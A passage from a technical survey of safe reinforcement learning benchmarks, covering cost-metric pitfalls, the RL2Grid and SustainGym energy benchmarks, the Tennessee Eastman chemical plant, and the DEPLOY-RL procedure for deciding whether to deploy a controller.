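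With Lagrangian methods, evaluation cost can be higher or lower than training cost because the weight on cost tends to rise and fall in cycles. If a policy's cost alternates between 5 and 45 from one epoch to the next, it averages 25 and appears to meet the budget exactly. The saved policy comes from one point in the cycle, so its evaluation cost will be close to either 5 or 45. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which discusses PPO-Lagrangian as an example, measures such oscillations by the largest violation in training and by how often the cost stays below the limit. A researcher can also evaluate the policies saved after each of the last ten epochs. If their costs vary widely, the result depends on when training stopped.

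A developer could choose the saved policy with the lowest evaluation cost. If that cost comes from a few random episodes, it may be low partly by chance, and the developer needs new test episodes to confirm the result.

### Average cost and how often limits are broken

Even a reliable evaluation cost is an average, so it can hide rare long violations, as in the earlier reactor example. A researcher can also report a violation rate, here the share of episodes over budget, but this doesn't show how far those episodes exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 25. One policy has a cost of 30 in each of ten episodes, while another has a cost of 20 in nine episodes and 120 in the tenth. Both have a mean cost of 30, but the first exceeds the budget by 5 in every episode, while the second exceeds it once, by 95. The second policy looks better by violation rate, at 10% against 100%, even though its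 one violation is much larger.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) ask separately how often and by how much each method exceeds its cost budget. They study policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task over several episodes. They constrain the expected cost of each episode, so a policy can't offset a high-cost first episode with lower-cost later ones.

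They also found a way to react to excess cost after training has ended. A second output of the policy's neural network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action. The method multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-\lambda\hat c}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a weight of $\lambda=2$ lowers the probability of the costly one from 50% to 12%. The weight starts at zero, and the usual Lagrangian rule updates it after each episode. In all five test environments, the mean cost per episode was lower than with the same kind of policy without the correction, but the final return also fell in four. The method cannot guarantee that a policy meets its budget, partly because it predicts the cost of only one step.

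Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) reduce the time that careful measurement takes with *CRAX*, a set of eight simulated robot tasks that runs on graphics processors and trains policies up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks. This speed allowed them to train each algorithm ten times per task and evaluate each final policy over 128 episodes. They chose ten training runs after finding that the uncertainty shrank quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. With a budget of 25, none of the seven safe-RL methods was best on every task.

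In their summary, an algorithm wins a task only if it has the highest reward among those with a mean cost below 25. Although this rule still relies on the mean, it would have prevented SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID from winning SafeOR-Gym's maintenance problem.

Tomilin and colleagues also report violations during training. Two policies may both finish with a cost of 20, though one reached it a tenth of the way through training and the other only near the end. The difference matters mainly if a policy keeps learning on a plant, where the early violations affect real equipment. Ray and colleagues had asked for a similar figure, but SafeOR-Gym's summary of its algorithms does not use one.

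Counting violations cannot replace the mean cost either. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method in which each violation may end the run for the purpose of counting rewards, and larger violations are more likely to end it. Without discounting, a run with a total cost of $G$ survives with probability $e^{-\lambda G}$, where $\lambda$ sets how severely violations count.

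With $\lambda=0.1$, a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode survives 37% of the time. A second policy, with a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest, has the same mean cost but survives 99% of the time. A third, with a cost of 0 in 37% of episodes and 10,000 in the rest, survives as often as the first, but its mean cost is about 6,300. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the mean cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same.

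They also note that the two measures agree if the accumulated cost follows an exponential distribution, where small totals are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. The survival probability then determines the mean cost. With $\lambda=0.1$, a mean of at most 25 corresponds to a survival probability of at least 29%. A researcher would need the whole distribution of costs to know whether this holds for a given policy.

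Another approach prevents a single episode from using far more than its share of the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) gives the policy a budget that changes at every step and rules out any action whose lowest possible future cost exceeds what remains. For example, a policy that has used 20 of its 25 units has 5 left, so it may not take an action that will lead to a cost of at least 8. This works when the outcome of each action is certain. For random outcomes, the paper replaces the exact remainder with a different quantity.

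SafeOR-Gym's evaluation table gives only the average total cost for most problems. On the maintenance problem, TRPO-Lagrangian met the budget with an average total cost of 19.9. If the evaluation used mean actions, all ten episodes were identical and each had this cost, so the policy broke or tried to break at least one limit in every episode.

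## RL2Grid and SustainGym: power grids and other energy systems

SafeOR-Gym's power problems mostly repeat the same demand in every episode, and its generator problem puts a price on unserved customers instead of counting them in the safety cost. In *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), demand and renewable generation vary between episodes, and a blackout breaks a constraint and ends the run. The team included researchers at MIT and engineers from the high-voltage grid operators RTE in France, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany.

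### A month on a simulated grid

RL2Grid runs on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source grid simulator. According to LF Energy, an open-source organisation that incubates Grid2Op, the simulator can be used to test RL, rules of thumb, optimisation or mixtures of these. The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which RTE launched in 2019 to encourage RL research on grid control, also use Grid2Op. Competitors chose their own inputs and small sets of actions, and each competition used different demand data, so the results are hard to compare. RL2Grid standardises the inputs, actions and reward. Its episodes last about 8,000 five-minute steps, or four weeks, compared with the one week common in earlier work.

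The policy must keep the grid running. Physical laws determine how power flows across the lines, so an operator can relieve an overloaded line only indirectly, in one of two ways.

Switching changes how the grid is connected. Each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that its lines, generators and customers connect to. Moving some of these elements from one busbar to the other redirects the flow of power. This costs almost nothing, but the number of possible arrangements is huge. A substation with seven elements has $2^7=128$ possible assignments, or 64 if mirror images count as one. After further exclusions, RL2Grid counts 55 actions for such a substation and more than 65,000 for the largest ones.

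Redispatch changes the output of conventional generators, and curtailment reduces the output of wind or solar plants. These actions need only one number per generator, but the operator has to pay for the changed schedule.

The benchmark has seven base grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. Scheduled maintenance takes lines out of service on all seven, and the policy receives the schedule in advance. On four of them, an "opponent" also disconnects random lines without warning, to imitate events such as storms. The smallest grid, with 14 substations and 20 lines, has no random failures.

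Each base grid has one redispatch task and several switching tasks with progressively more actions, making 39 tasks across all grids. To choose the actions for the easier levels, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues spent 72 hours simulating individual switching actions and ranked them by how long the grid kept running. The easiest level offers the 50 best actions, so a policy at that level benefits from this earlier search. On the larger grids, the hardest level offers about 70,000 actions.

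The reward combines a bonus for every step the grid survives, a term for spare capacity on the lines, and the operating cost of redispatch and energy losses. It therefore discourages overloads even when the learner has no constraints.

### One cost for blackouts and one for overloads

Each of the 32 switching tasks has two constrained variants, 64 in all. The first concerns blackouts. With $P_{G,t}$ for total generation at step $t$, $P_{D,t}$ for total demand and $N_{I,t}$ for the number of islands (areas cut off from the main grid), the cost is

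$$C_{\text{blackout}}(t)=\mathbb{I}[P_{G,t}<P_{D,t}]+\mathbb{I}[N_{I,t}>0].$$

The episode ends if demand goes unmet or an island forms, and "blackout" here means either event. The threshold is zero, so a policy complies only if no blackout ever occurs.

The second variant adds up overloads over the episode:

$$C_{\text{overload}}(t)=\sum_{\ell}\left(O_{\ell,t}+D_{\ell,t}\right),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}C_{\text{overload}}(t)<\tau.$$

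$O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 when line $\ell$ carries more than its thermal limit. If that lasts for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects the line to protect it, and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 while the line is out for this reason. If a line is overloaded for three steps and then stays disconnected for an hour (12 steps), the cost is $3+12=15$. An overload of 1% adds as much to the cost as an overload of 50%, and lines lost to maintenance or the opponent add nothing.

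The two variants suit different kinds of limits. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that most grid constraints must hold at every instant, but that operators may tolerate a brief excess on some lines. A budget for accumulated overloads suits those lines. For constraints that must always hold, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues use a cumulative cost with a zero threshold because popular safe-RL methods can work with it.

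RL2Grid gives two different thresholds for blackouts. The main text sets the threshold to zero, while the table of training settings lists 0 for overloads and 50 for blackouts. The table's labels are probably swapped. An episode's blackout cost is at most 2, so no policy could exceed a threshold of 50, yet the paper reports that the constrained learner frequently exceeded its thresholds.

### What the cost leaves out when a blackout ends the episode

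Let $p$ be the share of episodes that end in a blackout. Each blackout episode has a cost of 1 or 2 and all others have a cost of 0, so the mean cost lies between $p$ and $2p$. The blackout variant is therefore very close to a joint chance constraint, although it has the form of an ordinary CMDP.

However, the total cost doesn't show when the grid failed. A policy that blacks out on day 1 and one that blacks out on day 27 can both have a cost of 1. Neither is acceptable, but the second kept the power on for 26 days longer and is probably much closer to a working controller. Researchers therefore need to look at survival time as well.

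The zero threshold also means that a Lagrangian method can never lower its weight on cost during training, because the mean cost cannot be below zero. As long as every episode ends in a blackout, raising the weight increases the total penalty about equally for policies that fail early and late, so it does little to favour the one that lasts longer.

Discounting changes this slightly. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9 per step, so a blackout one hour ahead counts for $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of an immediate one, and a blackout tomorrow counts for almost nothing. The learner gains by postponing a blackout that is minutes away, but has little incentive to prepare for the next day's scheduled maintenance. The same factor applies to the reward, which is an odd choice for a task that lasts a month.

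With the overload cost, ending the episode early can even help a policy comply. Suppose the threshold is 50. One policy runs the grid for the whole month with 60 overloads, and another causes 30 overloads in six hours and then a blackout. Only the second stays within the threshold. SMPL prevents a similar problem by giving failure a lower reward than any full run could receive. In RL2Grid, a researcher could add the maximum cost for every step lost to a blackout, or count only completed months as compliant.

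### Survival on small and large grids

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and DQN (a form of Q-learning), on the switching tasks. They also trained each one with two rules that imitate human operators. Under the idle rule, the learned policy acts only when a line exceeds 95% of its capacity, and the controller otherwise does nothing. Under the recovery rule, the policy also waits, but the controller uses calm periods to return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time.

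The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived with 50 switching actions available.

| Grid | DQN alone | DQN, better rule | PPO alone | PPO, better rule | SAC alone | SAC, better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 36 substations, with random failures | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 118 substations | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
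| 118 substations, with random failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised PPO's survival from 0.74 to 0.99 and DQN's from about two days to 24 days. A policy that can act at every step can disrupt a grid that needed no help, particularly while it is still exploring at random. The rule prevents this, so the 0.99 reflects the policy and the rule together. An operator could install both, so it is sensible to test them together.

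The recovery rule did best on all three larger grids, but its highest average survival was 0.29 of the month, or about eight days. Redispatch was no easier. PPO averaged 0.17 on the smallest grid and between 0.08 and 0.25 on the others, and neither SAC nor TD3 exceeded 0.08 on any grid.

Training time may explain part of this. Every run had a 48-hour limit, and algorithms with the rules completed far fewer steps because the rules require extra calculation. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues also report that SAC and DQN did worse than expected on the smallest grid, and say they plan to use longer runs and better settings.

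Average survival gives only a lower bound on the share of months with a blackout. A month without a blackout has a survival of 1, so if the average is $s$, at most a share $s$ of months were free of blackouts. PPO alone therefore had a blackout in at least 26% of months, and the best controller on the 36-substation grid in at least 71%. An average of 0.99 could mean that 1% of months failed at the very start, or that 28% failed one day before the end. The published average does not distinguish between these cases, and either rate would be far too high for a real grid.

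These averages also come from the end of training. RL2Grid's tables contain no separate evaluation of the finished policies, so they cannot show a training-evaluation gap like the ones in SafeOR-Gym.

### More overloads with constraints than without

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues tested only one constrained algorithm in the RL2Grid experiments, PPO-Lagrangian, and only on the smallest grid with 50 actions. It controlled the grid badly and still often exceeded its thresholds. The constrained policies did worse than the unconstrained ones on a separate measure of how severe overloads are and how long they last.

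Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues suggest that the constrained learner overloaded more lines because it had trouble learning to operate the grid at all. This is plausible, because a policy must learn useful switching sequences before it can prevent overloads, and a large penalty early in training may make it less likely to try them. But the experiment does not rule out other causes. For example, the unconstrained reward includes a fixed penalty for disconnected lines that the constrained version omits, so the two learners differed in more than the constraint. Training at several thresholds, as Spoor and colleagues recommend, would show whether the constrained learner improves when the threshold is looser.

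Su and colleagues classify Lagrangian methods among those that can encourage a policy to respect a limit but cannot guarantee that it will. For hard limits, they point to methods that block or correct an unsafe action before it takes effect. These results cover one algorithm from one family on one small grid, so they are weak evidence about safe RL in general.

### The 2026 version with several controllers

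*PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer power-system benchmark, still cites RL2Grid in its March 2025 form. The main follow-up is *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark in which several policies share control of a grid, as regional control centres do. It divides the 14-substation grid among three policies and keeps the two costs, with thresholds of 0 for blackouts and 50 for overloads. Marchesini and colleagues also tested the trained policies on two years of data.

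| Controller on the 14-substation grid | Average survival in testing |
|---|---|
| Never acts | 0.18 |
| One policy, PPO | 0.38 |
| Three policies, MAPPO (a multi-policy form of PPO) | 0.79 |
| Three policies, QPLEX (a multi-policy form of Q-learning) | 0.04 |
| One policy, PPO-Lagrangian, blackout constraint | 0.04 |
| One policy, PPO-Lagrangian, overload constraint | 0.01 |
| Three policies, MAPPO-Lagrangian, blackout constraint | 0.19 |
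| Three policies, MAPPO-Lagrangian, overload constraint | 0.04 |

MAPPO's survival was about 0.84 in training, so the drop in testing was small. PPO's 0.38 is about half of the 0.74 in RL2Grid, but the conditions were different. The three regions together have 205 switching actions instead of the 50 best ones, and the reward weights had changed.

The best constrained learner survived about as long as a controller that never acts, and the other three did much worse. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues report that the constrained multi-policy learners tended to settle on a single change to the grid that freed some line capacity, but they still call the constraint results "promising". For blackouts, this is hard to reconcile with their definitions. An episode ends when demand goes unmet or an island forms, and an average survival of 0.19 means that at least 81% of test months ended early.

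In the overload results, PPO-Lagrangian had a survival of 0.01, which means it kept the grid running for less than seven hours on average. Staying below 50 overloads is much easier in seven hours than in four weeks, so a low overload cost may mostly reflect short episodes.

The idle rule was also less dependable than RL2Grid suggested. When several policies shared control of the smallest grid, survival with the rule was only about 0.2. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues think waiting gives the policies too few opportunities to discover switching sequences that require cooperation. On the 118-substation grid, MAPPO's survival on the switching task was close to zero.

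Redispatch on the large grid went better when measured as the share of the episode survived. In testing, PPO survived 0.67 of the episode and MAPPO 0.58, compared with 0.29 for never acting and 0.34 for a rule that only reconnects lines. These episodes last one week instead of a month, so 0.67 is about 4.7 days. RL2Grid's PPO survived 0.25 of a month-long episode on a 118-substation grid, which is seven days. Survival shares are therefore comparable only when the episodes have the same length. Even in days, these results do not show which policy was better, because the demand data differ and some of the one-week runs would have continued if the episode had been longer.

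### Security against any single failure

Grid operators normally require "N-1 security", which means the grid must keep running if any one of its components fails. RL2Grid does not test this, because its opponent disconnects some lines at random. A dangerous weakness therefore goes undetected unless the opponent disconnects the line that exposes it while the grid is vulnerable to that loss.

Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 90 megawatts each. Both are below 95% of capacity, so the idle rule does nothing, and both of RL2Grid's costs are zero. If one line fails and its power moves to the other, that line has to carry 180 megawatts. An operator who follows the N-1 rule would already be keeping each line at 50 megawatts or less, so a policy can have zero costs while running the grid in a state that the operator would not allow.

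Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues list this as a feature future benchmarks need, and propose checking every failure or using an adversary designed to find each policy's weak points. Checking every failure takes a lot of computation. On the largest grid, testing the loss of each of the 186 lines at every step would require about 1.5 million extra power-flow calculations per month. A benchmark could at least run the check on finished policies and report, as a further cost, how many single failures would have caused an overload.

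Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues list other differences between RL2Grid and real grids that matter for safety. RTE and similar operators manage hundreds to thousands of buses, and RL2Grid's demand data are realistic but synthetic. The simulator lets a line overheat and then disconnects it, whereas operators make every effort to prevent overheating. It also lets policies connect any element to either busbar, which real substations do not always allow, so a policy could learn to depend on a switch that doesn't exist. Grid2Op also leaves out fast transients and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment, so a policy that looks safe in five-minute steps could still cause problems in the seconds after a switching action.

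### SustainGym's five energy systems

RL2Grid draws its training episodes from a fixed collection of simulated months. But real energy systems change over the years, as drivers adopt new habits and operators build wind farms. *SustainGym* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes such changes in its benchmark. Its five environments cover systems smaller than a national grid.

| Environment | What the policy controls | How limits enter the reward |
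|---|---|---|
| EVChargingEnv | Charging rates at 52 or 54 stations, every five minutes for a day | Penalty for exceeding network and power limits |
| ElectricityMarketEnv | Price bids for an 80-megawatt-hour battery, every five minutes for a day | Penalty if the battery ends the day with a different charge |
| DatacenterEnv | Computing capacity available each hour for a month | Penalty for delaying jobs by more than a day |
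| CogenEnv | Three gas turbines and a steam turbine, every 15 minutes | Penalty for unmet electricity or steam demand and for breaking operating limits |
| BuildingEnv | Heating in each zone, every five minutes for a day | Penalty for deviating from the target temperature |

The charging environment is the most closely tied to real equipment. It simulates two charging networks, at Caltech and at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with data on actual charging sessions from 2018 to 2021. The reward at each step is

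$$r(t)=p(t)-c_V(t)-c_C(t),$$

where $p$ is the profit from delivering energy, $c_V$ the penalty for violations and $c_C$ a charge for carbon emissions. The environment can also repair actions. If the policy requests more current than the network can carry, it replaces the request with a nearby feasible one and rounds each rate to a level that the charger supports.

As in SMPL, the penalties are part of the reward. But in the charging environment, $c_V$ is already a separate term, so a user could easily remove it from the reward and return it as a cost for CMDP algorithms. In BuildingEnv, the default reward penalises energy use and the distance from the target temperature. It has no upper or lower temperature limits, but users can add them.

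### Training on one period and testing on another

For four of the environments, Yeh and colleagues trained one set of policies under the original conditions and another under changed conditions. They then tested both sets under the changed conditions. Write $J_{\text{new}}(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under the new conditions. The comparison measures

$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{new}})-J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}}),$$

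the loss from having trained under the old ones. This is more informative than comparing the old policy's returns before and after the change. Heating a building takes more energy in winter than in summer, so even a perfect policy's return would fall.

| Environment | Original conditions | Changed conditions | Result under the changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVChargingEnv | Summer 2019 | Summer 2021 | Policies trained on 2021 generally did slightly better |
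| DatacenterEnv | Grid emissions of May 2019 | Grid emissions of May 2021 | Almost no difference |
| CogenEnv | No wind power | 300 megawatts of wind | Policies trained with wind did worse |
| BuildingEnv | Summer 2004 | Winter 2003 | Policies trained on winter did much better |

The wind test shows why such results need careful interpretation. Wind power makes the demand left for the plant's turbines less steady. If customers use a steady 500 megawatts and wind output falls from 300 to 100, the turbines have to rise from 200 to 400. Yeh and colleagues expected policies trained without wind to struggle. Instead, with 300 megawatts of wind, these policies did better than those trained on it, both when one policy ran the whole plant and when each turbine had its own. Yeh and colleagues think the variable conditions were harder to learn in. The test therefore mixes the harm from unfamiliar conditions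 with the difficulty of training, and the second effect was evidently larger.

The small difference in the charging test doesn't show that the policies were robust either. Most RL algorithms in that test did no better than random actions, though a version of PPO in which the stations act separately did. A policy that has learned almost nothing about the drivers of 2019 is unlikely to do much worse when the drivers change.

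In an interview with Caltech, Christopher Yeh said that standard algorithms perform worse in environments that have changed over time. That is clearly true of the building, but the data centre and the power plant are exceptions. Yeh also said that algorithms with several policies tend to do at least as well as those with one, especially after a change. In the two environments where the team tested both kinds, the algorithms with several policies produced the best results among those trained under the original conditions. Yeh and colleagues suspect that training accustoms these policies to change, because each has to cope with the others' evolving behaviour.

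None of these tests shows whether a policy broke more limits after the change. If a charging policy's return falls from 4 dollars a day to 3, the drop alone doesn't show whether the cause was dirtier electricity, fewer charged cars or an overloaded network, which is the only safety problem of the three.

### Telling changed conditions from other gaps

The gaps in SafeOR-Gym appeared although the simulator stayed the same. In SustainGym, the conditions change, but the policy's inputs, available actions and reward formula do not. For example, even a perfect simulator of summer 2019 would not include the drivers of summer 2021. Yeh and colleagues distinguish such changes from the simulation-to-reality gap, which comes from errors in the simulator.

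A researcher can separate the first two effects by testing a frozen policy twice, on unused days from the original period and on days from the later one. With $C$ for the mean cost of broken limits, the total change is

$$C_{2021}-C_{\text{train}}=(C_{2019}-C_{\text{train}})+(C_{2021}-C_{2019}).$$

Suppose the cost is 20 at the end of training, 22 on unused days from 2019 and 60 on days from 2021. The change in conditions accounts for 38 of the increase of 40, and retraining on recent data may help. If the cost were 58 on the unused days from 2019, newer data would probably not help much. The researcher should then look for overfitting to the training days, or for a difference in how the policy acts in training and testing. Measuring the simulation-to-reality gap would take a third test, on the actual chargers.

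Yeh and colleagues divided the charging data into four periods and found the sharpest change in drivers' arrival and departure times between autumn 2019 and spring 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Their published test compares the summers of 2019 and 2021, so it does not test that transition directly. The environment includes data for all four periods, so researchers could train a policy on data from autumn 2019 and count how often it exceeds the network's limits on data from spring 2020.

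## The Tennessee Eastman process and DEPLOY-RL: deciding whether to deploy a controller

RL2Grid and SustainGym measure how well a policy performs, but an engineer still has to decide whether to install it. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this decision in *DEPLOY-RL*. It has three possible outcomes for a finished policy: deploy it, reject it, or abstain and leave the plant to a conventional fallback controller such as PID or MPC. They tested the procedure on a simulated papermaking line and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers have used to compare control methods since the early 1990s.

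### A chemical plant with shutdown limits

Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, described the process so that researchers could develop and evaluate control technology on it. Four gases, A, C, D and E, react to form two liquid products, G and H:

$$A+C+D\rightarrow G,\qquad A+C+E\rightarrow H.$$

The reactions give off heat, and two side reactions also occur. Vapour from the reactor passes through a condenser to a separator, which splits it into liquid and gas. A compressor sends part of the gas back to the reactor. The plant vents the rest to remove B, an inert gas that would otherwise build up. The liquid flows to a stripper, which takes out leftover reactants before the product leaves. A controller receives 41 measurements and can adjust 12 valves or similar actuators.

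The simulator shuts the plant down when it crosses any of these limits:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | up to 3,000 kilopascals above atmospheric |
| Reactor temperature | up to 175 °C |
| Liquid in the reactor | 2 to 24 cubic metres |
| Liquid in the separator | 1 to 12 cubic metres |
| Liquid in the stripper | 1 to 8 cubic metres |

The plant is unstable without control. In *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali report that a simulation with no controller lasts at most 3.16 hours from the original starting point.

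The original model also has 20 disturbances that a user can switch on. According to *SensorSCAN* (2022), a paper on fault diagnosis, seven are sudden changes in a process variable, five make a variable fluctuate more, one is a slow drift in the reactions, and two are sticking valves. Downs and Vogel left the other five unexplained.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tests controllers against these disturbances in 39 simulated runs of 48 hours each. Under basic feedback control, the plant shut down 15 times. In one run, an imbalance in the feed pushed the reactor to its pressure limit after about six hours. A conventional advanced controller kept the plant running in all 39 runs, and so did a general-purpose language model that adjusted the basic controllers' setpoints and switched on extra control loops.

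### Why a plant from 1993 is still in use

The model describes a real Eastman process. According to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022), Eastman changed some details to protect its proprietary rights but kept the features that make such plants difficult to control, including the hard limits and the slow measurements of chemical composition. Testing a new method on a full-scale plant takes considerable resources and can disrupt production, according to *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE*. The simulator is free, and it ran 252 hours of simulated operation in 56 seconds on an ordinary computer.

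A shared plant also makes results comparable. In *pyTEP*, Reinartz and Enevoldsen present a Python version of the simulator that Jang and colleagues used, and call the Tennessee Eastman process the go-to benchmark for machine-learning methods that detect faults in continuous chemical processes. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* still used it for this in November 2026. The US standards agency NIST has adapted the model for research on wireless networks and cybersecurity.

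The old code has weaknesses that matter for safety tests. Unless the user switches on random disturbances, repeated runs differ only in measurement noise and add little information, as in SafeOR-Gym's deterministic problems. Bathelt and colleagues found that the random disturbances changed with the numerical method used to solve the equations, because each extra calculation used up random numbers. Two researchers using different methods could therefore get different results for the same controller under otherwise identical settings. The revised code fixes this, adds eight random disturbances and lets users scale the strength of each one.

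### When a run counts as a failure

Jang and colleagues score a policy separately under each set of operating conditions $x$, such as a certain level of sensor noise combined with a certain delay in the actuators:

$$f(x)=1-\left(0.5\,v+0.3\,\text{CVaR}_{0.05}+0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the violation rate, $t_{\text{rec}}$ is the time the plant takes to recover, and $H$ is the length of the episode. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures tail risk by averaging the worst 5% of outcomes. The policy fails under conditions $x$ if the score is below 0.8, so it can lose up to 0.2 points and still pass.

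Suppose a policy violates its limits 20% of the time, has a tail risk of 0.2 and takes 10% of the episode to recover. It loses 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 points for these, so it passes with a score of 0.82. A Tennessee Eastman episode lasts 48 hours, so this policy would spend 9.6 hours outside its limits. If tail risk and recovery time were close to zero, a policy in violation almost 40% of the time would pass.

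The paper does not define tail risk. These examples assume that it measures how far the plant strays outside its limits, so that many small violations produce a low value. If each step instead counted only as a violation (1) or not (0), the worst 5% of steps in the example would all be violations and the tail risk would be 1. The score would then be below 0.6, and only policies that violate the limits up to about 3% of the time could pass. Depending on the definition, the formula could therefore permit about an hour and a half or about 19 hours of violations in a 48-hour run.

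When Jang and colleagues changed the weights by 20%, their main error rate moved by 1.2 percentage points. But raising the weight on violations from 0.5 to 0.6 would not rule out the policy in the example, because its score would fall to exactly 0.80, which still passes. The fixed weights also let a quick recovery make up for frequent violations. A cost budget on violations alone would prevent this trade-off.

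On the papermaking line, the limits concern quality. The paper's weight per square metre must stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. A violation rate of 20% would mean 96 minutes of substandard paper in an eight-hour episode, which would be expensive but not necessarily dangerous.

For Tennessee Eastman, Jang and colleagues do not list the limits that count as violations. These are very unlikely to be the shutdown limits alone, because the plant stops when it crosses one and cannot spend hours beyond it. If they were, a shutdown might add only one step to the violation rate, and a run that ended in a shutdown could pass unless the other two terms were large. Alhazmi used a simpler test, in which a run fails if the plant shuts down for any reason within 48 hours.

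### Searching for conditions that cause failure

A policy may fail only under rare combinations of conditions. If one combination in 10,000 causes a failure, random testing takes 10,000 runs on average to find one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that search for failures instead. These measure how close each run came to breaking a limit and use the result to choose the next conditions. On Tennessee Eastman, such a method would try conditions similar to those of a run in which pressure peaked at 2,950 kilopascals, but not those of a run that peaked at 2,750.

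Such a search can look for any failure or the most likely one, or estimate how often the policy fails. If it finds no failure, more runs increase confidence but do not prove that none exists. Searches for individual failures tend to converge on one and miss others, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

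The share of failures in a search doesn't estimate the failure rate in normal operation either. Suppose a hot feed occurs in 1% of normal operation but in 100 of a search's 200 runs. If 40 of the hot-feed runs fail and all other runs succeed, the search has a 20% failure share. The estimated rate in normal operation would be 40% of 1%, or 0.4%.

DEPLOY-RL begins with 50 simulated runs. From these it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the policy's score under untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests the conditions with the highest value of

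$$a(x)=-|\mu(x)-0.8|+2\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x).$$

The first term favours conditions whose predicted score $\mu$ is close to the pass mark, where it is hardest to tell success from failure, and the second favours conditions with a large uncertainty $\sigma$. The weight $w$ is higher for conditions expected to be common in the plant's operation, and $\gamma$ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. Jang and colleagues rescale the first two terms and cap $w$ at 5.

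With these settings, the last term can outweigh the others. Suppose that, late in the search, a common condition has a weight of 3, a predicted score of 0.95 and no uncertainty. Its value is $-0.15+0+6=5.85$. A rare condition with a weight of 0.2, a predicted score at the pass mark and the greatest possible uncertainty has a value of $0+2+0.4=2.4$. The search would choose the common condition, although the policy is clearly safe there. Favouring common conditions helps to estimate how often a policy fails overall, but it makes the search less likely to find a rare hazard.

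### Calibration on about 500 policies

The plant's owner first writes a "deployment contract". It specifies which operating conditions to expect and how often, the largest share of conditions under which a policy can fail without counting as unsafe (5% in the experiments), the allowed error probability (10%), and the fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful.

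A small neural network, trained on 200 other policies, uses a summary of the search results to estimate the risk that the policy is unsafe as a number $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. This estimate may be wrong, so Jang and colleagues correct it with conformal calibration, which uses a model's errors on known cases to limit its likely error on a new one.

Suppose an engineer has 99 policies whose safety is known and sorts the network's errors on them from smallest to largest. If a new policy comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in this order, so the chance that it exceeds the 90th smallest error is at most 10%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that this holds however poor the model is, but that a poor model produces limits too wide to be useful.

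Jang and colleagues trained about 500 calibration policies, using 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds. They ran each policy under fresh conditions drawn from the contract, because the search deliberately overrepresents conditions near failure. With $y=1$ for an unsafe policy and $y=0$ for a safe one, the error is

$$s=\max(0,\;y-\hat p).$$

Safe policies have an error of zero, so only underestimates of danger count. The safety margin $q$ is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. The procedure deploys a policy if $\hat p+q\le 0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p>0.05$ and abstains otherwise. With $q=0.02$, it would deploy a policy with a predicted risk of 0.01, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.20.

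If the procedure deploys an unsafe policy, then $\hat p$ was at most $0.05-q$, so the error was at least $0.95+q$, which is larger than $q$. By the argument about sorted errors, the error exceeds $q$ with a probability of at most 10%, so the probability that the procedure deploys an unsafe policy is also at most 10%.

The rule depends heavily on how well the network recognises unsafe policies. If 50 or more of the unsafe calibration policies have predictions below 0.95, $q$ exceeds 0.05 and the procedure cannot deploy anything. If fewer than 50 of the 500 policies are unsafe, $q$ is zero and the procedure never abstains.

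The proof rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies | Picking the best of several policies, or using a different training method |
| The calibration runs are separate from the search and from the network's training | Reusing runs from the search |
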